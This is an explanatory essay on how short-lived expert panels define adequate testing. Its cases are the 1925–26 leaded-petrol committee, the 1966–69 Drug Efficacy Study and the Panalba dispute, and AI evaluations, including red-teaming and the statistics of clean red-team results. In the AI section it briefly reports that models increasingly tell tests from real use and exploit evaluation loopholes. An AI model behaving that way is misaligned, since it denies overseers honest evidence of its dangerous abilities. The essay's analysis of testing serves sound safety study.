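# How Short-Lived Expert Panels Define Adequate Testing, from Leaded Petrol to AI

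## What expert panels do when they define an adequate test

An advisory panel is a group of outside experts that advises a public body but cannot decide for it. Among other things, governments use such panels to settle how much testing a new technology needs, and of what kind. American officials asked outsiders this question about leaded petrol in the 1920s, medicines and nuclear reactors in the 1960s, and hormone-disrupting chemicals in the 1990s. Several governments have asked it about artificial intelligence (AI) in the 2020s. The experts, who generally have other jobs, meet for some months or years, write down an answer and disband, but their answer continues to affect regulators, companies and the public.

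When an expert panel defines an adequate test, it writes a test standard that sets out what testers must measure and how, who does the testing, and what result is good enough.

### Four decisions in one test

A test standard contains four separate decisions, though it can look like a single technical finding. For example, a school planning a canoe trip on a lake needs to know which pupils can safely go. It must first decide what to measure, such as swimming speed or the ability to stay afloat after an unexpected fall. It then needs a method, perhaps swimming fifty metres in the school pool, fully clothed. It must also choose who runs the test. The canoe hire firm has offered to do it for free, but the firm loses a fee for every child who fails. Finally, the school must set a pass mark.

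Any of the four can go wrong while the others are sound. Speed would be the wrong thing to measure even if the teacher timed it perfectly. A child could pass fairly in the warm pool and still get into trouble in the colder lake. The hire firm might run a scrupulous test, but parents would have no way of knowing. Research on swimming can't set the fifty-metre requirement by itself, because the distance also depends on how much risk the parents accept and how many children the school is willing to keep out of the lake.

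Regulators call the pass mark the acceptance criterion. Validation means showing that a method gives repeatable results and measures what it is supposed to measure. Comparing pool results with what the same children manage in cold water would be a small step in validating the pool test. The hire firm is like a sponsor, the company that makes a product and seeks its approval, and its fee creates a conflict of interest, a financial or other tie that could bias judgement. A panel need not make all four decisions. It may name the quantity and the method but no pass mark, in which case somebody else will set one.

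### Why agencies ask outsiders, and on what terms

Agencies that employ their own scientists still consult outside experts, partly for knowledge their staff lack and partly for political reasons. Hilary Babcock, an infectious disease researcher who has advised the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, said in Michigan Public's *The U.S. relied on these science advisers* (2026) that officials there know the literature but don't work in hospitals, so they lack an intuitive sense of what it takes to turn a finding into practice. Stuessy and Marchsteiner (2024) note in *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, an overview for Congress, that a panel also gives officials a forum for potentially controversial topics. These include test standards that may keep a product off the market, and an agency that can point to independent experts has some protection from criticism.

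A temporary panel has one task and dissolves when the task ends or its term runs out. Examples include the Drug Efficacy Study, which reviewed medicines already on the American market between 1966 and 1969, and the group of independent experts who wrote Europe's code of practice for AI. A standing committee continues indefinitely while its members rotate, so it can revise its own test standard when the product changes. A temporary panel is no longer there to do this after it dissolves. But busy specialists may agree to eighteen months more readily than to an open-ended commitment, and members who expect no reappointment have less reason to please the agency.

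In the United States, the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 governs both kinds. Congress passed it out of concern that advisory committees had multiplied and that their operations were neither consistent nor transparent. The current text, the U.S. Congress's *Federal Advisory Committees* (2022), covers most groups that the President or an agency sets up or uses for advice, unless every member is a federal employee. Their conclusions are not binding. Before a panel may meet, the agency must file a charter that states the panel's objectives, its scope, the time it needs, its annual cost and the official who will receive the advice. The membership must be "fairly balanced" in its points of view, and the rules must guard against undue influence from special interests and the officials who appoint the members. Meetings are open to the public, with advance notice and detailed minutes, and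 officials who want to close one must give their reasons in writing. A federal employee must attend each meeting and can adjourn it.

These rules do not apply to committees that the National Academy of Sciences creates. An agency may use their advice only if no agency managed or controlled the committee.

A panel created by an agency ends after two years unless the agency renews it, for at most two years at a time. Congress can set a different term by statute, and if it exempts a committee from the limit, that committee ends only when Congress passes another law. Statutes required 58% of the 1,021 committees that agencies reported in fiscal year 2023, according to Stuessy and Marchsteiner. Many of the rest are "standing" committees only because someone keeps renewing them.

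The Act is enforceable, but mostly on matters of procedure. *Key U.S. science panels are being axed*, a *Nature* analysis that Scientific American reprinted in April 2026, reports that the Department of Health and Human Services closed 77 panels in 2025, compared with two in fiscal year 2024. White House officials called the panels they had dissolved redundant, unnecessary or ineffective. The analysis also reports that in March 2026 a judge temporarily blocked new appointments to a federal vaccine panel because its membership probably lacked the balance the law requires. So a court can stop an agency from packing a panel, but the Act does little to stop an agency from letting a panel lapse or not following its advice.

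### Where the science stops

Under the Act, experts advise and officials decide. *The Fifth Branch* (1990), Sheila Jasanoff's study of how science advisers shape American federal policy, argued that this division does not match the one between science and policy, though people often assume it does. Advisers help to draw the line between science and policy while giving advice that appears to report only the science. Jasanoff's later summary, *Expertise and Regulatory Science*, gives as a key insight of the book that nobody fixes this line in advance.

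University researchers work to open-ended schedules, publish their results, and answer to peers who usually agree reasonably well on what a good study looks like. Regulators often rely on unpublished studies by companies or agencies, done on a timetable set by statute, with a great deal of money depending on how the results are interpreted. *Procedural Choices in Regulatory Science* (Jasanoff, 1993) points out that molecular biologists, toxicologists and epidemiologists may honestly disagree about what counts as an adequately controlled experiment. So when a panel declares a test adequate, it has often chosen one profession's practices over another's. It has also judged whether a false alarm or a missed harm is the worse mistake.

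In American disputes over cancer-causing chemicals in the 1970s and 1980s, for example, regulators had to estimate the risk to people exposed to low doses from animals that developed tumours at high doses. They assumed that no dose was perfectly safe, that risk fell in a straight line as the dose fell, and that humans were as sensitive as the most sensitive test animal. Industry called these assumptions scientifically untenable and demanded review by impartial experts. Regulators had made the assumptions because the data were incomplete, and had leaned towards caution because they had a duty to prevent harm. *Judgment Under Siege* (Jasanoff, 2005) recounts how an influential 1983 report by the National Research Council defined risk assessment as purely technical, and how this view outlasted the findings of the report's own background studies, which had identified value judgements throughout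 the process.

The Environmental Protection Agency gave its science advisers too little say in one dispute and too much in another. In the late 1970s, while reviewing the limit for ozone in air, the agency insisted that defining "adverse health effect" was a policy matter outside its advisers' role. It faced a lawsuit and widespread criticism. At the next review it let the advisers discuss the definition, and won their support for a risk method that had troubled their predecessors. The second dispute was over Alar, a chemical that growers used on plants. Agency staff concluded from animal tests that Alar posed a cancer risk and should come off the market. The advisers judged every one of those studies too flawed to use, a scientific opinion that also kept Alar on sale while the agency asked the manufacturer for more tests. The new tests apparently confirmed the danger, and environmentalists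 suspected that industry had captured the panel.

Jasanoff argues that agencies should keep the distinction. Scientists and policymakers should argue out the grey areas together, but the scientists' role should stay institutionally separate "for symbolic reasons", because a panel that looks political loses its power to certify anything. This is uncomfortable, because the panel's authority then depends partly on a picture of its work that its members know is incomplete. The evidence is also thin, with only four cases from two American agencies. The best of them is judged a success because nobody seriously opposed the outcome, but an uncontroversial standard can still miss the harm.

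Acceptance still matters if anyone is to use a panel's advice. *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (David Cash and colleagues, 2003) found that efforts to put science to use are more likely to succeed when the people who must act on the information see it as relevant to their decision (salient), technically sound (credible) and the product of a fair process (legitimate), all at the same time. A companion paper, *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002), examines trade-offs among the three. Testing panels could face one too. Company engineers know which tests are feasible, so a panel that includes them may write a more relevant standard, but outsiders may trust it less. The research looked at environmental problems such as North Atlantic fisheries, so applying it to product testing is an extrapolation, though a natural one.

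### Testing AI models

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. Capability tests consist of problems for the model to solve, often taken from a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule. In red-teaming, testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, for example by asking indirectly for dangerous instructions. Safeguard tests check whether a model's filters and refusals withstand determined attempts to get past them. The developer may run all of these tests itself or bring in an external evaluator.

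Developers compare the results with thresholds, levels of capability at which they have said they will act, for example by adding protections or holding back a release. A model crosses a danger threshold by doing too well, whereas a drug fails by doing too little. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. It also counts twelve companies that published or updated safety frameworks that year, most of them under no legal duty to do so.

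AI tests can become outdated quickly. FrontierMath is a set of hard mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI. When Epoch AI launched its most difficult level, Tier 4, in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. Suppose that fourteen months later a new model solved nearly all of it. The tier would then be saturated, meaning that its scores could no longer distinguish between the strongest models. An American panel that convened on launch day with a normal two-year charter would still have ten months left. If its standard had defined a worrying model as one that scores at least 50% on Tier 4, that threshold would already have stopped distinguishing between frontier models. A panel can avoid this by naming the ability it cares about and leaving the choice of benchmark open, but then somebody has to keep choosing benchmarks after the panel disbands.

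According to Bengio and colleagues, models also increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release.

### What a clean result can prove

Even if the questions are fresh and the model behaves naturally, there is a limit to what a given number of trials can establish. Kaur (2026) calculates this limit in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. If a model responds harmfully to 1% of prompts, the chance that it responds harmlessly to all of *n* independent prompts is 0.99ⁿ, which falls just below 5% at 299 prompts. So a tester who clears a model only if all 299 responses are harmless will wrongly clear a model with a 1% harm rate less than one time in twenty.

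The required number of clean prompts is roughly three divided by the rate of harm, so it grows as the harm gets rarer. A rate of one harmful response in a thousand requires about 3,000 clean prompts, and one in a million requires about three million. The arithmetic is exact once somebody has chosen the 1% and the 5%, but choosing them takes judgment. One bad answer in a hundred might be tolerable if it is an insult, but not if it is a workable recipe for a nerve agent.

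Kaur then considers a fixed number of test prompts. Suppose a model is tested on AdvBench, a public benchmark of 520 harmful requests, to learn whether its harm rate is one in a thousand or half that. If none of the 520 prompts produces a harmful output, the odds that the model has the higher rate fall only to 77% of what they were. Even 100,000 prompts without a harmful output cannot halve the odds of a given rate against half that rate if the given rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. For harms rarer than that, Kaur advises looking for other kinds of evidence instead of asking for bigger benchmarks. One reproducible harmful output is enough to show that the model can produce it, but no number of harmless outputs can show that it can't.

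Skilled attackers can do much better than a fixed list of prompts, provided that their methods separate dangerous models from safe ones. In one of Kaur's illustrations, an attack works 90% of the time on an unsafe model and 10% of the time on a safe one. A single failed attack then cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. The same reduction would take about 4,400 ordinary prompts at a harm rate of one in a thousand. If the attack works 90% of the time on both, its failure gives no evidence about whether the model is unsafe. A standard that requires only the attack's success rate on the model under test cannot distinguish these two cases.

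## The US Surgeon General's committee on leaded petrol, 1925–26

In January 1926 the committee's seven American scientists reported that they had found no clear poisoning among drivers and garage workers who had used leaded petrol for about two years. They knew this did not prove the fuel safe, and they asked the government to keep investigating. The government did not, and lead stayed in most American petrol for half a century.

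### Deaths among the workers

In the early 1920s a General Motors team under Thomas Midgley discovered that a little tetraethyl lead, a liquid lead compound, stopped engines from "knocking". Knock is the rattle of fuel burning too abruptly under high compression, and preventing it allowed manufacturers to build more powerful and efficient engines. Sales began in February 1923 under the name "ethyl", which did not mention lead. General Motors and its partners set up the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation the next year to market the product.

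Concentrated tetraethyl lead, the additive in leaded petrol, attacks the nervous system and can enter through the skin. *A 'Gift of God'?* (Rosner and Markowitz, 1985) reports that in late October 1924, five of the 49 workers in the tetraethyl lead plant at Standard Oil's works in Bayway, New Jersey, died within days, and 35 others suffered tremors, hallucinations and other severe symptoms. At least six more men died at plants in Dayton, Ohio, and Deepwater, New Jersey. Workers at Deepwater called their building "the House of the Butterflies" because poisoned colleagues snatched at insects that were not there. New York City, Philadelphia and other places banned leaded petrol.

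General Motors was already paying for a government study of leaded petrol's safety, in which the US Bureau of Mines exposed animals to exhaust fumes. The contract at first let the company comment on manuscripts before publication, and later required the company to approve them. The Bureau published reassuring preliminary findings the day after the fifth Bayway worker died. Public health specialists at Harvard called the work inadequate. One of them, Alice Hamilton, the country's leading authority on industrial poisons, wanted an investigation by a public body "beyond suspicion".

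Hugh Cumming, the Surgeon General and head of the federal Public Health Service, convened a conference in Washington on 20 May 1925, two weeks after the Ethyl corporation suspended sales. The U.S. Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925) records that Cumming told the delegates the Service could investigate and inform the public but had no power to stop a sale. Almost everyone accepted that the concentrated liquid was dangerous to make, but they disagreed about whether the diluted fuel and its exhaust were dangerous too.

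Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, calculated that a man on a busy street might inhale half a milligram of lead in ten hours. One milligram a day was thought almost certain to cause poisoning eventually. Joseph Aub of Harvard pointed out that nearly all the people and animals exposed in the experiments had absorbed lead, whether or not they seemed ill. The body stores lead in the bones, so longer exposure would raise the amount. David Edsall, dean of Harvard's medical school, warned that for every recognisable case of lead poisoning there were many people with vague ill health that doctors easily overlooked. He thought the hazard needed long and careful study before general use of leaded petrol continued.

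Two health experts, Matthias Nicoll and Haven Emerson, then proposed that a committee report by 1 January and that distribution stop until it did. Company representatives objected to the halt, and the final resolution only endorsed the corporation's own temporary suspension as wise. Grace Burnham of the Workers' Health Bureau, a labour organisation, won agreement that only public funds would pay for the investigation and that the results would go to a second public conference with labour represented.

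### Two hundred and fifty-two men

Cumming appointed seven members. William Howell, a physiologist at Johns Hopkins University, chaired the committee. The others were Edsall, public health professors from Yale and Vanderbilt, a Harvard pharmacologist, a Chicago chemist, and Minnesota's chief health officer. They first met on 15 June 1925 and signed their report seven months later, on 17 January 1926. James Leake, a Public Health Service surgeon, ran the study with the Service's own doctors and chemists. Its published account, the U.S. Public Health Service's *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (1926), thanks several outsiders for help with the lead analysis, including a chemist from the Ethyl corporation.

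The committee judged that animal experiments could not settle the matter and that it needed to study people who used the fuel in ordinary conditions. Its January deadline left no time to expose a new group and wait for results, so Leake's team went to south-western Ohio, where leaded petrol had first gone on general sale and some customers still had supplies. The team examined 191 drivers, garage hands and petrol handlers in Dayton and Cincinnati, along with 61 workers from two industrial plants with a known lead hazard. It included the plant workers to check its method, since tests that found nothing in men who worked in lead dust would be useless for anyone else.

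Each man spent a little over an hour with four doctors. The first took his work history, gave him a random number, removed any badge or button that might reveal his employer, and told him not to discuss his job. The other doctors and the laboratory staff knew him only by his number and did not know what he had been exposed to. They took his blood pressure, tested his eyesight and muscle strength, and looked for two signs that lead had entered his body: lead in the faeces, and "stippled" red blood cells, which have visible specks. The examinations in the two cities took fifteen days.

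| Men examined | Number | Main exposure | Share with definite stippling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers, Dayton city cars | 36 | Exhaust from unleaded petrol | 12% |
| Drivers, Dayton utility company | 77 | Exhaust from leaded petrol | 12% |
| Garage workers and petrol handlers | 21 | Unleaded petrol | 24% |
| Garage workers and petrol handlers | 57 | Leaded petrol | 46% |
| Workers at two industrial plants | 61 | Lead dust | Over 90% |

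The figures come from the report of the Surgeon General's committee (1926). Lead in the faeces followed the same pattern. The two groups of drivers excreted practically identical amounts, while the men who handled leaded petrol excreted more than those who handled the ordinary kind. The comparison group had only 21 men, so chance could explain part of the gap. But the most heavily exposed handlers also excreted the most lead, and the committee thought the fuel was probably responsible.

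The study found that some workers had absorbed lead from leaded petrol. The committee still passed the fuel because it in effect required only that workers show no recognisable illness. It called the extra absorption slight compared with that of men in the lead plants, and it found no detectable symptoms of lead poisoning.

One man's case shows how much depended on the word "recognisable". He had spent four and a half months filling 50 to 70 cars a night with leaded petrol in a badly ventilated garage, and he probably had the heaviest exposure of anyone examined. He reported months of drowsiness, twitching arms, and pins and needles, the kind of indefinite complaints that Edsall had warned about in May. A hose had also drenched his face twelve days earlier, and his field of vision had narrowed. Carbon monoxide in the garage could explain some of his symptoms, and he was soon driving a lorry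 again. The committee recorded the case only as an eye irritation.

By Kaur's arithmetic for clean test results, the absence of clear poisoning among the 134 men who drove on or handled leaded petrol is still compatible with a true rate of roughly one in 45. Examining more men would have lowered that figure, but it would not have helped detect harm that takes longer to appear than the typical two years of exposure, such as harm from lead that settles in the bones for a decade.

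The study also included only adult men, so it could not show effects on children. Leaded petrol had never made up more than 5% of sales in either city, so the streets held far less lead than they would if every car burned leaded petrol. And since both groups of drivers breathed the same city air, comparing them could not detect harm from that air.

### "No good grounds" for a ban

The committee concluded that there were "at present no good grounds for prohibiting" leaded petrol, provided that it contained no more than one part of tetraethyl lead in 1,300 and was properly regulated. It acknowledged that it had studied few people for a short time. It also warned that widespread use might create conditions very different from those in Ohio, and that even the slight storage of lead it had seen might eventually lead to poisoning or to "chronic degenerative diseases of a less obvious character".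 The committee therefore said that the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse" and urged the Surgeon General to ask Congress for money to continue it.

The second conference adopted the report unanimously on 19 January 1926, with Hamilton and Burnham present. The Public Health Service then drafted regulations for the states to adopt. Makers of tetraethyl lead would have to test their workers' blood regularly and take anyone with rising stippling off the job, even if he was not ill. Only main distribution centres could mix the liquid into petrol, and at least 40 of the men who did this work would be examined repeatedly, with the results sent to the Surgeon General. Pumps would carry a warning not to use the fuel for cleaning, and garages would need permanent ventilation. These were serious precautions for the people most exposed to the concentrated liquid, but they included no continuing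 medical checks on drivers or city residents.

Later writers disagree about whether industry had captured the committee or the deadline had rushed it. Nriagu (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*, argues that the May conference was "engineered" to lend scientific credence to continued sales. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *50 years ago Building the case against lead* takes a similar view. Rosner and Markowitz write that the committee appears to have rushed to judgment, but stress that its members saw their study as interim.

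Some evidence suggests that industry captured the inquiry. Frank Howard, who spoke for the Ethyl corporation and called its additive an "apparent gift of God", asked the Surgeon General to take on the inquiry. Emery Hayhurst of Ohio's health department argued at the conference that 27 months of sales should already have revealed any poisonings. According to Rosner and Markowitz, he was also an Ethyl consultant, which the public did not know.

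But neither man sat on the committee, and Edsall, who did, had criticised both the Bureau of Mines study and the company's own. The members published findings that were awkward for the industry and asked for more research that it would not control. Nicoll and Emerson, not the industry, proposed the deadline, and they had wanted sales stopped in the meantime. "Rushed" therefore seems the fairer description of the committee. The companies gained much more control after it dissolved.

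### Kehoe's rule

The government did not fund the follow-up studies. Robert Kehoe, a Cincinnati physician whom General Motors had hired in 1924, argued that, since the committee had found no immediate danger, research should continue "at the expense of the industry most concerned", under the Public Health Service's supervision. By his own account, the Service's staff helped plan his first study and saw the data. Sales resumed in 1926. *Ethyl* (Kovarik, 2005) puts the leaded share of American petrol at 90% between 1930 and 1976.

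Kehoe became medical director of the Ethyl corporation and head of the Kettering Laboratory at the University of Cincinnati. The lead industry built and equipped the laboratory for him, financed most of his research and paid his salary, except for one dollar a year that the university paid. For about forty years, most American research on lead came from this laboratory. Kehoe told the university's president that the laboratory was the only source of new information on safe levels of exposure.

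At the 1925 conference, Kehoe promised that the company would stop distributing leaded petrol at once if anyone showed that it was an actual hazard, but he argued that so useful a product should not be discarded "on the basis of opinions". The historian Alan Loeb later gave the name "Kehoe rule" to the principle that a product stays on sale until somebody demonstrates harm. Henderson wanted no general use of such a substance until it was proved harmless.

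A serious argument for Kehoe's position was that nobody can prove a substance harmless to everyone under all conditions, so Henderson's rule, taken literally, would forbid almost anything new. Leaded petrol also saved fuel at a time when Americans worried about running out of oil. But harm that develops slowly is hard to demonstrate, and people go on being exposed while scientists try. Nriagu reports that Loeb saw Ethyl would do well either way. If the fuel was harmless, the company had been right to sell it, and if it was harmful, the public would bear the damage during the years it took to prove.

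The committee had proposed permitting leaded petrol provisionally, with publicly funded monitoring. Once Kehoe took over the monitoring, most of the evidence that could end sales had to come from his laboratory, which depended on those sales. The same problem arises when AI developers pay their outside testers.

### Patterson's challenge

Kehoe's case rested heavily on the claim that lead was a normal part of the human body. In 1925 he had reported lead in the excreta of a comparison group from Columbus, where ethyl petrol had never been on sale. Aub and Edsall, whose own group rarely found lead in unexposed people, thought he had made an error or missed some exposure. *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe* (Needleman, 1998) describes two later comparison groups with similar problems. One was made up of Dayton workers who did not handle tetraethyl lead but worked at a plant that did. The other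 was from a remote Mexican village where people ate from dishes containing lead. Kehoe found lead in both groups and took this as proof that it was natural. He also maintained that the body excreted as much lead as it took in, and that lead was harmless below a certain threshold.

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, was measuring lead isotopes to work out the age of the Earth when he found far more lead in his samples and reagents than theory allowed. He traced the excess to contamination and built a laboratory with filtered air and purified water to keep it out. Kehoe and other lead researchers had not taken these precautions, so stray lead had raised all their readings, including those of their comparison groups.

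In a 1965 paper, Patterson distinguished typical lead levels from natural ones, which Kehoe had treated as the same. From geochemical evidence, he estimated that pre-industrial air held about 0.0005 micrograms of lead per cubic metre. The air in American cities held more than one microgram, some two thousand times as much. He estimated that a typical American's body held about a hundred times the natural amount of lead. Measurements of Greenland ice, deep-sea tuna and ancient mummies, which Needleman also describes, supported the conclusion that modern exposure came mostly from human activity.

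This did not by itself prove that anyone was ill, since a level a hundred times the natural one can still be harmless. Patterson went further and wrote of "severe chronic lead insult" to the average resident of the United States, a judgement that Caltech credits with helping to galvanise the environmental movement. His firmest result was that if everyone in an industrial country carried lead, a study comparing exposed people with "normal" ones could miss a harm that both groups shared. The same objection applies to the 1925 study of Ohio drivers.

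Kehoe reviewed Patterson's paper for the journal and recommended publication, partly so that Patterson would "display these faults". At a Senate hearing the next year, Kehoe said he had more experience in the field than anyone else alive, and that there was not the slightest evidence that city people were absorbing more lead from the air than in 1937. Patterson testified that city dwellers' blood contained 0.17 parts per million of lead, compared with 0.11 outside the cities, and blamed the air. By Patterson's account, visitors from Ethyl had earlier offered him research money for favourable results, and he had lectured them on how their product was poisoning people. According to Needleman, Patterson then lost contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute.

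In 1970 the new Environmental Protection Agency, under pressure to regulate lead in petrol, paid the National Research Council to study lead in the air. The Council made Kehoe a consultant and left Patterson out.

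## The Drug Efficacy Study, 1966–69

Under Kehoe's rule, a product stayed on sale until somebody proved it was harmful. American law had reversed that burden for medicines in 1938, after the drug Elixir Sulfanilamide killed 107 people. Manufacturers then had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe before selling it. Except for a few antibiotics, they did not have to show that it worked.

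In 1962 Congress required manufacturers to show that their drugs worked, including drugs the FDA had already approved. Between 1966 and 1969 the Drug Efficacy Study, a set of temporary panels under the National Academy of Sciences, rated those older drugs. The panels often relied on their members' own experience because nobody had run a proper trial. The FDA then made a rule against accepting that kind of evidence from manufacturers, and the courts upheld it.

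### A law that reached backwards

Senator Estes Kefauver began hearings on the drug industry in December 1959. The U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware later reviewed the testimony in *Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Ass'n v. Richardson* (1970). Charles May, a professor of pediatrics, warned the senators against trusting doctors' collected impressions, which he said had kept the profession believing in leeches for hundreds of years. Harry Dowling of the University of Illinois described the placebo effect, in which patients improve because they expect to, and said that only a comparison between groups of patients could separate a drug's effect from chance. Eugene Beesley, president of Eli Lilly and chairman of the Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Association, agreed that a company should supply "substantial evidence" for its claims before it introduced a new drug.

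President Kennedy told Congress in March 1962 that more than 20% of the new drugs the American Medical Association had listed since 1956 did not live up to at least one claim when tested. Kefauver's proposals were nevertheless close to failing until that year's scandal over thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects. According to Mintz (1969), in *FDA and Panalba*, the disaster led Congress to pass them without an audible dissent.

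The law defined substantial evidence as "adequate and well-controlled investigations, including clinical investigations", by qualified experts, from which such experts could "fairly and responsibly" conclude that the drug does what its label claims. The Senate Judiciary Committee had considered asking instead whether most experts supported a claim, but decided against this because it expected responsible experts to disagree often about medicines. A claim could therefore pass without majority support if sound studies backed it, but expert opinion alone was not enough.

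Lemke (1979) points out in *Competitive Problems in the Drug Industry*, a review for a Senate committee, that a drug could be rated "effective" even if it worked less well than one already on sale.

Manufacturers of older drugs had two years' grace. In 1966 about 4,000 formulations that the FDA had approved between 1938 and 1962 were still on the market, and they contained some 300 distinct active chemicals. The agency's staff were already fully occupied with new applications. The commissioner, James Goddard, believed only the Academy could do the job, because it could call on the country's leading specialists.

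### Thirty panels

The FDA signed a contract with the Academy in June 1966 and paid for the work. A Policy Advisory Committee with members from medicine, pharmacology, medical sociology and the drug industry wrote the guidelines. Thirty panels of six specialists evaluated the drugs, each panel covering a field such as anaesthesia, allergy or heart disease. The National Academies' *The Drug Efficacy Study 1966-1969* (2013), a guide to the study's archive, lists files that include professional and scientific societies' nominations for chairmen and the chairmen's nominations for members.

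In July 1966 Goddard ordered every manufacturer of a drug from those years to submit the drug's formula, its current label, five to ten key publications and any unpublished data that bore on the claims, all within 60 days. The National Research Council reprinted the order as *Federal Register Announcement of 9 July, 1966*. The panels could ask a company for more, read the FDA's files and add literature they knew themselves. But they had no power to search a company's records, so they depended on companies to hand over unpublished work.

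Panels judged each claim on a label separately. A drug that a company sold for five conditions needed five verdicts, and in all the panels made tens of thousands. They had six ratings to choose from:

- effective
- probably effective
- possibly effective
- "effective, but", with a reservation attached
- ineffective
- ineffective as a fixed combination, for products that mixed two or more drugs in set proportions

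The policy committee passed the reports to the FDA, whose commissioner could accept or reject each finding.

The guidelines let panels consider more than controlled trials. They told members to use the scientific literature along with their own "informed judgment and experience", according to a passage quoted by the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware in *Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Association v. Finch* (1970). If the evidence left a panel in doubt about a drug that doctors respected or had used for years, it could record that fact in its verdict.

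The panels examined about 4,000 formulations from 237 firms, according to a later count by the Delaware court, which had earlier given a figure of 2,800 products. They rated about 7% (roughly 280) as ineffective or ineffective as fixed combinations. They found a considerable number effective, but most were rated "probably" or "possibly" effective, or had good evidence for only some of the uses on their labels.

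### What the panels saw

Edward Freis chaired one of the two panels on heart and circulation drugs, which together reviewed about 300 products. In *Cardiovascular Drugs*, an editorial on the experience, Freis (1970) wrote that many claims rested on "flimsy evidence". Several categories had no well-designed controlled trials. Companies often offered a few testimonials from doctors who had not tried to allow for their own bias or for the placebo effect.

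Long-acting nitrates, tablets sold to prevent the chest pain of angina, show how misleading such testimonials could be. Angina attacks vary from day to day and season to season. In one carefully designed trial, half the patients on placebo reported fewer attacks over the first two to four months, and none of the long-acting tablets did better than the placebo. A doctor who prescribed the tablets and asked patients how they felt would have recorded many apparent successes. The panel found no conclusive trial in favour of the drugs, so it relied on published reports and its members' clinical experience.

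Freis attributed some drug mixtures to "wishful thinking, blind faith, and ignorance", including one that combined vitamins with Rauwolfia, a plant extract that lowers blood pressure. But the evidence was good or excellent for digitalis, a heart drug, and for many diuretics and blood pressure drugs. Freis concluded that adequate testing was possible when people had enough interest and support to do it.

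### Panalba

Panalba was a capsule that combined two antibiotics, tetracycline and novobiocin. The Upjohn Company of Kalamazoo, Michigan, began selling it in 1957, a year after the FDA approved it. The Sixth Circuit, the appeal court that eventually decided the case, cited the company's figures in *The Upjohn Company v. Robert H. Finch* (1970). Upjohn said that 23,000 doctors prescribed Panalba regularly and that sales of Panalba and its sister products came to more than $30 million a year.

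Five panels reviewed drugs against infection. All thirty members agreed that fixed combinations of antibiotics should come off the market. A patient who needs one antibiotic and receives two risks side effects from both, and a doctor cannot raise the dose of one without raising the other. Careless use also helps resistant bacteria spread to people who never took the drug. The panels found no adequate and well-controlled study in support of Panalba and rated it ineffective as a fixed combination for every use on its label. Many patients who took Panalba no doubt recovered, since the tetracycline in it worked against a broad range of infections, but nobody had shown that adding novobiocin helped them.

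Herbert Ley, who succeeded Goddard as commissioner, told senators that about one patient in five would have an allergic reaction to novobiocin, usually an unpleasant rash but in a smaller number of cases severe, temporary liver damage. Upjohn had reported twelve deaths among Panalba users, eleven of them from blood disorders. A panel recommended taking novobiocin off the market even on its own, by six votes to none for the injection and five to one for the oral form. The FDA instead kept it on sale for serious infections that safer drugs could not treat.

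In December 1968 the FDA announced plans to stop certifying Panalba. It gave Upjohn 30 days to produce evidence, and later added 120 more. Upjohn and another manufacturer, E. R. Squibb, used the time to solicit letters from doctors. Almost 3,500 letters supported the combinations, some repeating wording the companies had suggested, and ten supported the FDA.

In March 1969 an FDA inspector searched Upjohn's files and found controlled studies that the company had sponsored in 1960 or earlier. The agency's rules had required Upjohn to submit them in 1964 and again in 1966. One was a double-blind trial of 50 people with pneumonia, in which neither patients nor doctors knew who was taking which drug. It found Panalba no more effective than tetracycline alone. In other studies, Panalba produced lower blood levels of each antibiotic than that antibiotic taken alone. Upjohn explained that nobody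 could draw valid conclusions from the studies. Fifty patients are too few to rule out a small benefit, but the results agreed with a rating that the panels had reached without them.

### Pressure and secrecy

Ley told Upjohn on 1 May 1969 that the FDA would stop certifying Panalba and have it recalled. Four days later the local congressman arranged for the company's president to meet Robert Finch, the cabinet secretary whose department included the FDA. On the morning of 9 May Finch's office told the agency to hold a hearing first, which would have kept the drug on sale for at least months. The same morning an investigator for a House subcommittee asked to see the FDA's files. Finch withdrew the instruction that afternoon, soon after learning that the files would reveal his role. Mintz also reports that Finch's defenders said Upjohn had misled him into believing the FDA had broken a promise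 to hold a hearing.

The panels had finished their reports by then, but their five chairmen continued to defend the findings. They all signed a "white paper" on antibiotic combinations and submitted it to the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, whose editor rejected it without explanation. Almost half the association's income came from drug advertisements in the journal, including full pages for Panalba. The *New England Journal of Medicine* published the paper, and the chairmen gave sworn statements for the court case that followed.

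Upjohn sued in its home city. Judge Wallace Kent ruled in July that the company had no automatic right to a hearing, but he barred the FDA from stopping sales until 30 days after it had dealt with the company's objections. He did so partly because the agency had refused to name the panel members, whom Upjohn's lawyer called "faceless judges". The Academy had insisted on anonymity to protect the members from commercial pressure, and it published all 180 names only on 8 July 1969.

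Given the letter campaign and the approach to Finch, the Academy had good reason to fear such pressure. But anonymity also kept outsiders from checking whether a panel member had worked for a manufacturer or its competitor. Meanwhile, the industry had members on the policy committee above the panels, and the committee's executive briefed the manufacturers' association on progress in October 1967. The anti-infective panels were still not lenient towards some of the industry's most profitable products. However, their anonymity gave Upjohn a complaint that a judge took seriously, and publishing a list of members and their ties would have answered it in advance.

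### The FDA's definition

In September 1969 Ley issued a final order against Panalba. Upjohn had submitted 54 documents, of which he counted only three as even partly controlled studies, and he judged all three inadequate. On the same day the FDA published a regulation that spelled out what an adequate and well-controlled study was. In the version that took effect in May 1970, a study report had to:

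1. state the study's objectives clearly;
2. show that the patients had the condition in question, that the method of assigning them to groups minimised bias, and that the groups were comparable in matters such as age and severity of illness;
3. explain how the investigators observed and recorded results, and how they limited bias among patients and observers;
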